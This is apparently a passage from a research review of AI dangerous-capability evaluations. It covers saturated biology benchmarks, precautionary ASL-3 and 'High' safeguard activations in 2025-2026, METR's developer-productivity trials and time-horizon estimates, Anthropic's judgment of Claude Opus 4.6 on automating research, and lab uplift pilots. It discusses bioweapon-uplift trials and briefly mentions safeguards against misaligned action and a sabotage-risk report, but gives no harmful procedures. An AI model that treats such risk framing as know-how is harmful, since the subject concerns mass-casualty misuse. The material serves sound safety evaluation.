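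The same calculation applies to research. Failing GPQA was a good reason to doubt that a model could help a chemist with difficult problems, but a passing score is weak evidence of how much work the chemist will get done. Almost all the virologists in a SecureBio project expected that a model matching their performance on such questions would make them much more productive. Models had already been beating the median virologist on the test for about a year when SecureBio asked whether they used language models in their work. All of them said no, so the models were not yet raising their output.

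### A test that stopped being useful

OpenAI's test of long-form questions about biological threats lost its value as models improved. The test, which OpenAI developed with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, covers five stages of creating a threat, from the initial idea to release. Anterola and colleagues describe it as partly saturated by the time of GPT-4o in 2024. By GPT-5, in August 2025, it was saturated at all five stages, so they excluded it from their main indicators of biological risk.

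While models were failing some of the questions, the results could help OpenAI argue that a model lacked the knowledge to guide an attacker. Once models answered nearly all of them correctly, the test could no longer support that argument. It also could not show whether a more capable model was more dangerous than GPT-5, because both would get the same score.

Passing did not show that an attack had become likely, either. Anterola and colleagues treat an attack as a chain of stages, where the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage:

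P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

They consider the long-form questions a measure of the first stage, ideation, where the main barrier is information. If an attacker working without AI would get through that stage 60% of the time, even perfect advice there could multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7. A larger increase would have to come from the later stages, which depend more on materials, equipment and practical skill. A perfect score on a test of the first stage is almost no evidence of how much a model would help with those later stages.

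Anterola and colleagues warn that automated laboratories and AI tools for designing biological molecules are already weakening the later barriers. They also note that an attacker blocked on one route can sometimes take another, so multiplying the chances of getting past each barrier on a single route understates the risk.

For the same reason, their proposed threshold treats expert-level performance on the virology test as a precondition rather than a trigger. Models already perform at that level, so the test result can't help anyone decide when to act. Evidence that models help attackers at the stages that still hold them back is still lacking.

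Developers can respond by writing a harder test, as OpenAI did with TroubleshootingBench, introduced with GPT-5. This helps for a while, but a written test of laboratory problems will still have many of the same limitations. Tests of AI research ability followed a similar pattern in 2025.

### Do the biology tests measure weapons risk?

Epoch AI reviewed what eight AI companies had published about their biology evaluations. Automatically graded question tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. It found no published biology evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

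The three most common tests were the virology test and parts of LAB-Bench and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. Epoch AI considered the virology test by far the most informative because it was designed to test practical knowledge relevant to working with animal viruses. LAB-Bench tests general biology, and many of the questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy resemble science quiz questions.

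Outsiders had difficulty judging the evaluations that might have been more informative. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and defined significant additional risk as a fivefold improvement over using the internet alone. The internet group scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would be 125%. Anthropic had not published the scoring rubric or the range of possible scores, so readers couldn't tell what the threshold meant. Epoch AI accepted that some secrecy was justified to avoid helping attackers, but thought this didn't explain every omission. It also noted that companies have an incentive to test too little, since a worrying result brings extra restrictions.

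None of the evaluations fully addressed the skeptics' main objections, that making a weapon takes physical skill and a well-equipped laboratory. Epoch AI thought that answering them would probably require wet-lab trials. A trial that supplies the laboratory can overstate the danger, because it removes an obstacle that a real attacker would face. A short trial with modestly motivated volunteers may underestimate what a determined person could do over a year. The first large wet-lab trial came later and tested whether people with a model did better at laboratory work.

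Question tests are still worth running, as Epoch AI also argues. They are easy to repeat, and they are the only biology evaluations that allow simple numerical comparisons between companies and over time. A developer can run them on every new model and save the slow, expensive studies for models that score well, as OpenAI does under its framework. A question test can serve as a cheap early warning because it only has to show when a closer look is worthwhile, not prove that a model is dangerous.

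That defense holds only while some models still fail. Once they all pass, every model triggers the warning, and a developer has to investigate them all or find another way to choose which to investigate. The warning can also come too late, as the virology test did.

Tests of research ability also involve a trade-off between being informative and being easy to create. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the old format is now obsolete. That format used short, text-only problems that were easy to grade and that experts could solve. New tests would have to give up at least one of those features, for instance by using problems that no person has solved or by having human judges assess AI work as they would a colleague's. Such tests would reveal more about research ability, but they take more time and money to create.

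Epoch AI concluded that existing evaluations did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop weapons. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because those evaluations could no longer rule out the danger.

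## Safeguards adopted in 2025 because danger could not be ruled out

Until the spring of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released their models on the grounds that none could help much with making a weapon of mass destruction. Between May and August, each company released a model without making that argument. Each applied stronger safeguards because its tests could not rule out that the model had crossed a capability threshold, though none concluded that it had. OpenAI did the same for hacking in February 2026. Such a decision is a *precautionary activation*.

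### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it kept the model at ASL-2 but reported a "substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". It then decided to apply ASL-3 safeguards to its next top model even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company did this because it wanted the protections ready before they became necessary and expected to have to refine them in use.

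Anthropic released that next model, Claude Opus 4, in May. Its *System Card* (2025) states that "we cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks for Claude Opus 4" and calls the safeguards a "precautionary, provisional action". The company was confident that Opus 4 fell short of the next level, which concerns help to state weapons programs, and it ruled out ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan: "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

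The evidence was mixed. On two long automated tasks covering steps in acquiring a virus, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling ASL-3 out and scores above 80% as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, while Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte thought Opus 4 substantially raised the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, no more than earlier Claude models had and well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27.

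### The planning trial

Anthropic also ran a trial of attack planning. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed, so refusals did not affect the results as they had in 2024. Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic defined uplift as the average score with the model divided by the average score without it.

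| Group | Average score | Uplift | Range if the internet-only score is exactly 25% | Range if both scores are uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 | 1.2 to 2.1 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 | 2.0 to 3.0 | 1.4 to 4.4 |

Anthropic had concluded that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, which the company judged too close to 2.8 to rule out ASL-3.

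The error ranges support that judgment. If the internet-only score is taken as exactly 25%, the Opus 4 group's range of 50% to 76% gives an uplift between 2.0 and 3.0, which includes 2.8. But the internet-only score was uncertain too, and an error of a few points there changes the ratio more than the same error in the Opus 4 score. If the ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, the uplift for Opus 4 could be too high or too low by a factor of about

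exp(√((13/63)² + (13/25)²)) ≈ 1.75

which gives the last column of the table. If they instead describe the spread among participants, with nine people in each group, the range is about 1.8 to 3.6. It includes 2.8 either way.

Sonnet 4's range also extends above 2.8 when the uncertainty in both scores is included. Anthropic had also tested an earlier version of the model, which was probably less capable than the one it released. The trial alone was therefore not enough to rule out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4, and the case for ruling it out depended on the model's weaker results in the other tests.

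The figure of 2.8 dates from the tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Before that trial, Anthropic had registered that an average score of 80% would indicate ASL-3 capability and that a score below 50% would suggest several key steps were wrong. Further threat analysis then produced the limits of 2.8 and 5 for a "real-world" trial, in which people would also need materials, equipment, practical skill and persistence. Anthropic applied similar limits to written plans to be conservative. A model can probably improve a plan on paper more than it can improve a real attempt, so a written trial should reach the same limit sooner.

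Outsiders, including Epoch AI, could not tell how Anthropic had set these limits. In 2025, Anthropic considered 2.8 the highest acceptable uplift and treated a wide range above it as uncertain. Its *Risk Report* (2026) instead lists 2.8 as the ASL-3 threshold.

Using a ratio causes another problem. If scores cannot exceed 100%, no model can reach the limit of 2.8 times uplift once the internet-only group scores above 36%. That group's error range went up to 38%, so a slightly better-prepared group could have scored high enough to make the limit impossible to reach.

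Changes in grading also affected the results. Anthropic first reported an uplift of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Deloitte's updated rubric lowered it to 1.53, a change twice as large as the gap between Opus 4 and the limit. On the updated rubric, Opus 4 reached 2.53 about three months later. The groups were small, but the increase is better evidence that the models were improving at this kind of help than either number is of how dangerous they were.

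Every participant's plan contained critical failures, including those written with Opus 4. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people using Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical failures than the internet-only group. The higher scores therefore mean that the plans were less flawed, not that any would have worked. A two-day trial can't show whether an attacker could find and fix the remaining failures over several months.

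### ChatGPT agent, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and GPT-5

On July 17, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could research a topic across many websites, operate a browser and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) announced that the company would treat the product as High for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI defines High as the level at which a model "could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", and it did "not have definitive evidence" that this model had reached that level.

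Most of ChatGPT agent's test results were close to those of o3, which OpenAI had placed below High, as BGR reported. It did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. It got the highest score of the models on finding errors in laboratory protocols, but scored below the median expert's 42%. It was clearly better at combining scattered sources. SecureBio chose ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

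OpenAI argued that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of the High threshold, and that recent improvements, though each might look minor, could together push a model over it. This is a good reason not to judge each model only against the one before it, since if every step is small, no single step will seem to justify new safeguards. But this reasoning also makes the timing somewhat arbitrary, because OpenAI could have made much the same argument one model earlier or later.

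To assess the danger, OpenAI also had seven biosecurity experts use a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They thought it could reduce days of research to minutes, and that graduate students and scientists working outside their own field would benefit most. It still got some details wrong, which could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. Much of the help the experts described would be just as useful for legitimate research.

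Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on August 1, says the model has "enough technical knowledge in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to set off an early alert (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A model reaches Google's CBRN threshold if it can give a person or group with few resources significant help, enough to substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties. Google needed further study to decide whether Deep Think had reached that threshold, and added safeguards in the meantime.

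Gemini 2.5 Pro had already set off the equivalent alert for hacking. Google responded by adding safeguards and testing more often, but concluded that neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Deep Think had reached the hacking threshold.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 later in August, it again had no definitive evidence and described the model as on the cusp of High. This time it treated the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for future updates that might be more capable. It also treated the rest of the GPT-5 series as High.

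### The first precautionary rating for hacking

In November 2025, OpenAI judged that its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below its High threshold for hacking capability, but expected its models to cross that threshold soon. It reached the same judgment about GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI changed the rating with GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company could not "rule out the possibility that it may be capable enough" to reach High.

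OpenAI explained its reasoning more fully for cybersecurity than it had for biology. It studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced weaknesses, running an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It chose a test for each skill and set a passing mark. A model that fails any of the tests probably lacks a skill that a severe attack requires, so OpenAI can rule out High. OpenAI calls passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High, partly because the simulated networks have no active defenders and one of the tests covers only web applications.

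GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests, but on two of them it barely differed from GPT-5.2-Codex. The two models did equally well on professional hacking-competition problems. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can consistently find and exploit real weaknesses in web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. Yet OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High when it no longer had grounds to rule that rating out, but the published scores do not show a jump in consistency between the two models.

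Public descriptions of the ratings tended to omit these qualifications. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune (2025) had said ChatGPT agent's High rating meant that the model could give novices meaningful help, but OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that it could.

### What an activation depends on

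Whether a developer activates stricter safeguards depends partly on how much proof of safety it demands, and that standard can change from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% on a long virology task, a result that could not rule ASL-3 in or out. Anthropic considered the other evidence and kept the model at ASL-2. Three months later, Opus 4 stayed below the limit for acceptable uplift, but Anthropic placed it at ASL-3. Both decisions are defensible, but the move from ASL-2 to ASL-3 suggests a sharper change between the models than the test results show.

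Whether a developer activates safeguards also depends on how well it tests. If its only tests are question sets on which models already score near the maximum, it may have to activate safeguards even for a fairly harmless model, because the results cannot rule out danger. A developer that hardly tests at all will have no results that would lead it to activate them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and gave only Anthropic credit for a trial with human participants. OpenAI had run one in 2024, but with GPT-4. So when a company has not activated safeguards, that is reassuring only if its tests could have caught a dangerous model.

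Companies also have commercial reasons not to activate safeguards, which cost money and can annoy customers. Perrigo points out that Anthropic's policy is voluntary and that the company judges its own compliance. Activating safeguards might therefore be an admission that a company would rather not make, which would make it more believable.

But the burden can also be small. Anthropic's main new safeguard at launch was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. The company expected them to add only moderate computing costs, and it gives exemptions to vetted users, such as life-science companies. Google's protections against theft of the model already met the standard for its threshold. Caution can also improve a company's reputation. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative,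 a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction, praises OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence and calls this approach essential.

Since first activating ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has required it for any model with similar or greater general capabilities, which it judges by comparing scores on automated tests. It reserves the expensive planning trials for models below the frontier, which might qualify for the weaker safeguards. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on this basis, and the February 2026 Risk Report gives Opus 4's trial result in place of one for Opus 4.6. This is a sensible use of a testing budget, but it means that the later activations themselves add little evidence. The automated scores add some, because by then the best results on the two virology tasks were 89% and 91%, both above the level that Anthropic had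 treated as ruling ASL-3 in.

In May 2025, Anthropic said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the model did not need the stronger protections. Nine months later, it still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk Opus 4 and its successors posed.

### Two readings of the activations

The activations may be a sign that the gap was closing. Two trials in early 2024 had found no significant benefit from using a model to plan an attack. In Anthropic's trial, people with Opus 4 scored two and a half times as high as people with only the internet, a difference probably too large to be due to chance. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 "performed qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. Three companies with separate models and procedures also decided, within about ten weeks, that they could not rule out danger.

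A skeptic can reply that the evaluators had simply run out of informative tests. No participant wrote a plan without critical failures, and the experts who examined Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent still found serious errors. OpenAI's main reason for treating GPT-5 as High was to prepare for later models. There was also almost no evidence from real laboratories. Anthropic's 2024 pilot study of basic laboratory work found no benefit from Claude, but it had only eight participants, too few to settle the question.

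A developer's decision to activate safeguards is strong evidence that a model has crossed the threshold only if the developer is much more likely to activate them when a model has crossed it than when it has not. This follows from Bayes' rule, which applies to benchmark scores in the same way.

Suppose an observer starts with a 20% estimate that a model has crossed the threshold. The other numbers here are also invented.

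| Developer's rule | Activates if crossed | Activates if not crossed | Estimate after activation | Estimate after no activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate only on strong evidence of danger | 70% | 5% | 78% | 7% |
| Activate unless danger can be ruled out | 95% | 40% | 37% | 2% |
| Activate on the next top model regardless | 100% | 100% | 20% | – |

Because a precautionary rule requires safeguards unless danger can be ruled out, a decision not to activate them is strong evidence that a model is safe, but activating them is only weak evidence that it is dangerous. Anthropic decided to activate them for Opus 4 before it had finished testing the model, so an observer would learn much more from the test scores than from the safety level.

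The three companies' decisions also cannot be counted as independent, because their evidence overlapped. All three used SecureBio's virology questions, for example, so a flaw in that test would affect all of them. An initial estimate of 20% that models of that generation had crossed the threshold would rise to about 77% if the three companies had activated their safeguards independently and each had followed the middle rule. With the overlap, and on otherwise the same assumptions, the figure would be somewhere between 37% and 77%. It would be lower if some of the companies had decided in advance.

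Still, ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic tested Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 at about the same time, with largely the same tests, and ruled out ASL-3 only for Sonnet 4. If the tests had been useless, Anthropic would have had to treat both models the same way. It could use them to distinguish a more capable model from a less capable one, but not to locate the danger threshold, which could have been anywhere between the two models or above both.

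## Measuring help with machine-learning engineering, 2025 to early 2026

While AI developers struggled to rule out danger in 2025, METR found that the benefits of AI models were also hard to measure. In its randomized trial that year, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although they thought they had worked faster. Over the following year, models became able to complete much longer programming tasks, and Anthropic's staff reported large productivity gains. But METR's second trial, with newer tools, gave unreliable results because so many programmers avoided working without AI.

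Most of this evidence is about software engineering in general. It matters for AI research because much of that research is writing code, fixing it and running experiments with it.

### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which METR paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they knew well. On average, they had contributed for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI for each task. Listing the tasks first matters because AI can inflate other measures of output, for instance by making code wordier or encouraging people to split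 one task into several.

When developers were allowed to use AI, they could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers finished 246 tasks averaging two hours each and reported their own working time.

| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on working time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
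| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured effect of AI ran from 2% to 39% more time. The developers predicted how long tasks would take reasonably well (the correlation with actual times was about 0.6), but they misjudged the effect of AI. For example, a developer who spent 119 minutes on a task and believed AI had cut the time by 20% would think the task would have taken about 149 minutes without AI, while the trial's estimate implies 100 minutes.

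Screen recordings show part of the reason. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they had to write prompts, and they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects so well that it had little to add, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors had. Inexperience with Cursor was a less likely explanation, because developers who had used it before slowed down by a similar amount. The trial was too small to measure each factor separately. Its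 result is compatible with large gains for people starting a small project or working in unfamiliar code.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

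*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the returning developers' result as essentially unchanged. This is wrong, because the 19% in the first trial was a slowdown and the 18% in the second was a speedup. If the two trials are treated as independent, a shift this large would happen by chance about 2% of the time. Better tools are a likely cause, but only some of the original developers returned, and they brought different tasks, which could also have caused the shift.

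METR thought the true benefit was probably larger than its estimates because more developers than before were unwilling to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take about two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

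Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 70% on the other three, an average of 28%. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

This assumes developers know which tasks AI will speed up. The first trial casts doubt on that, although people who have used newer tools for months may judge better. The estimates are therefore probably too low, but it is hard to say by how much.

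Other problems affected the tasks that developers did submit. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they didn't know how much time to report. METR concluded that its data were "very weak evidence" about the size of the improvement since early 2025. It considered assigning each developer, instead of each task, to work with or without AI. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would make those who depend on AI even less likely to join.

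### Time horizons

METR also measures what models can do on their own. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. When a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at a two-hour task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four file names. One of the longer ones, which takes eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. METR paid skilled contractors to do most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each model then attempted each task about eight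 times, and METR fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which Kwa and colleagues found was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If a model's 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is a fifth of that, the curve predicts 80% success on 12-minute tasks and 20% success on five-hour tasks.

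The next table gives METR's estimates as first published using its larger set of 228 tasks. The estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except the one for Opus 4.6, which Blockchain News (2026) reported.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
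| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14.5 hours | 6 to 98 hours |

From 2019 to early 2025, the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR estimated from the larger task set that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts the estimates for all models in the same direction.

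In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours. This figure is still very uncertain because only 31 tasks in the test take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from removing the handful of tasks in RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning engineering, on which Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

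The estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the estimated 80% horizon nearly doubled, from slightly more than an hour to just over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had made the curve slope more gently, which raised the predicted success rate on very long tasks.

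Equal multiples of task length may not represent equal progress, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks get only slightly harder for models as the time they take humans rises from about 2 to 30 minutes, and much harder beyond that. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This suggests that each doubling in 2025, when the best models were already past 30 minutes, took more improvement than some earlier doublings.

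### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Its policy at the time required extra safeguards against misaligned action for any model that could. Anthropic had written automated tests to rule out this ability, but Opus 4.6 passed most of them.

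Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6, with experimental supporting software, made a piece of low-level AI code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. With the standard software, the model's best result was 190-fold, so the earlier tests may have understated what it could do. The model failed to write a compiler that could handle the harder test programs, a task that Anthropic also estimated at 40 hours.

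A second set consisted of small AI research projects, including alignment research. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out a model's ability to replace an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so the test could not rule out this ability for either model.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether three months of improvements to the supporting software would probably enable Opus 4.6 to replace an entry-level researcher. At first, 11 people answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the other five and concluded that each had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

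The same people estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice as much work in the same time. Some said it had finished a week-long task in less than a day with human help. But they found that it had trouble managing ambiguous week-long tasks by itself, setting priorities, and revising a plan when new information came up.

Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, but placed it in a "gray zone" and expected that models could well cross the threshold in the near future. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered a higher bar, full automation of research in AI or another important field. It judged that Opus 4.6 was far from that bar and that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was "very low".

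### METR's review of the evidence

Anthropic gave METR nonpublic information for its review of this part of the risk report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but finds that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show it.

METR's main criticisms were about the survey. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher would have given the same answer as someone who thought it impossible. Sixteen such answers can't establish that a risk is very low. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any number.

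The follow-up could also have biased the result. Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied a higher risk, so corrections could only lower the number of worrying answers. If some of the other 11 had also misunderstood the question, Anthropic would not have found out. METR had no reason to think that the company had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for counting that person as a no and expected the company to correct this. The survey's title and wording also made clear that Anthropic was trying to rule the threshold out.

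A separate problem was that even a perfect survey about replacing researchers would not rule out a dangerous speedup in AI research, which could happen without full automation. If models did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, AI could still advance much faster.

METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. It also considered the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating any dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use only exists after release, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to release a model. METR's independence was also limited, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, although it neither did so nor removed anything.

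### Why the measures disagreed

METR's 2025 trial and Anthropic's survey involved different models, so part of the difference between a 19% slowdown and a 100% gain is probably due to real progress. But even in early 2025, models did well on tests and in simpler experiments while slowing down the developers in METR's trial.

The choice of tasks explains some of this. One earlier trial found that AI cut working time by 56%, but participants were building a very basic web server, a task that probably resembles much of the models' training data. METR's time-horizon tasks are also unusual in having complete instructions and automatic scoring, and the people METR times on them are new to the work. On a small set of problems in METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' success rates matched what the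 contractors' times predicted rather than what the maintainers' times predicted.

If the same ratio held in the 2025 trial, a task that took one of its developers two hours would have been a 10- to 36-hour task on METR's scale. The curve for a one-hour horizon, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, gives the model only about a 4% to 12% chance of completing that task alone. The curve for a 12-hour horizon, such as Opus 4.6's, gives roughly a 30% to 55% chance. These figures are rough, and a model can help without finishing a task by itself, but they show how a model could do well on one-hour tests and still be of little use to an expert on a two-hour job.

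How much reliability a user needs depends on the time it takes to check the work. Suppose a developer first gives a task to an AI and, if the result is no good, starts again by hand. The expected time is

c + (1 − p) × w

where c is the time spent on prompting and checking, p is the chance that the AI succeeds, and w is the time the task takes by hand. For a two-hour task, with invented values for c and p:

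| Chance that the AI succeeds | Prompting and checking take 30 minutes | Prompting and checking take 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 138 minutes | 168 minutes |
| 25% | 120 minutes | 150 minutes |
| 50% | 90 minutes | 120 minutes |

With 30 minutes of overhead, the AI saves time only if it succeeds more than 25% of the time, and with 60 minutes the threshold rises to 50%. A developer who knew these numbers could avoid a slowdown by using AI only when it was worthwhile. The developers in METR's first trial could choose when to use AI and were still slower, which fits with their overestimating how much it would help. Some may also have accepted a slower pace because working with AI took less effort.

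Checking can also take up colleagues' time. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers from the software-analytics company Faros AI. By May 2026, individuals were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than those gains. A survey of individual productivity would miss much of this.

People can also misjudge their own work in surveys. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated how long the work would have taken without AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, their median gain would be about 34% instead of 100%. Their error need not be the same, since they had a much better model and knew how it tended to behave. People may also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and counting the time saved on those tasks overstates the increase in valuable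 work.

Anthropic used its survey to assess both how useful Opus 4.6 was and whether it could replace a researcher. If staff tend to overrate AI, the model was less useful than they reported, but their doubts that it could replace a researcher are more reassuring. METR's criticisms of the wording and the follow-up suggest the opposite bias on the replacement question, so the survey could have overstated how useful the model was while understating how close it was to the threshold.

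## Controlled trials of AI help in biology, 2025–2026

Trials of AI help in biology can provide evidence of both usefulness and danger, because legitimate laboratory work and misuse require many of the same skills. For example, a model that explains clearly how to grow cells helps both a student learning the procedure and an attacker who needs cells to produce a virus.

A test can add to the evidence that a model is dangerous even if nobody in it does anything dangerous. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, biologists in one exercise were asked to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. According to Anthropic, no other single test gave a stronger sign that the model might help experts create novel weapons.

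### A pilot study with ten people

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet.

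Three of the five people with o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, a result at least this favorable to the o1 group would still occur by chance about 26% of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which could have hidden some of the difference between the groups.

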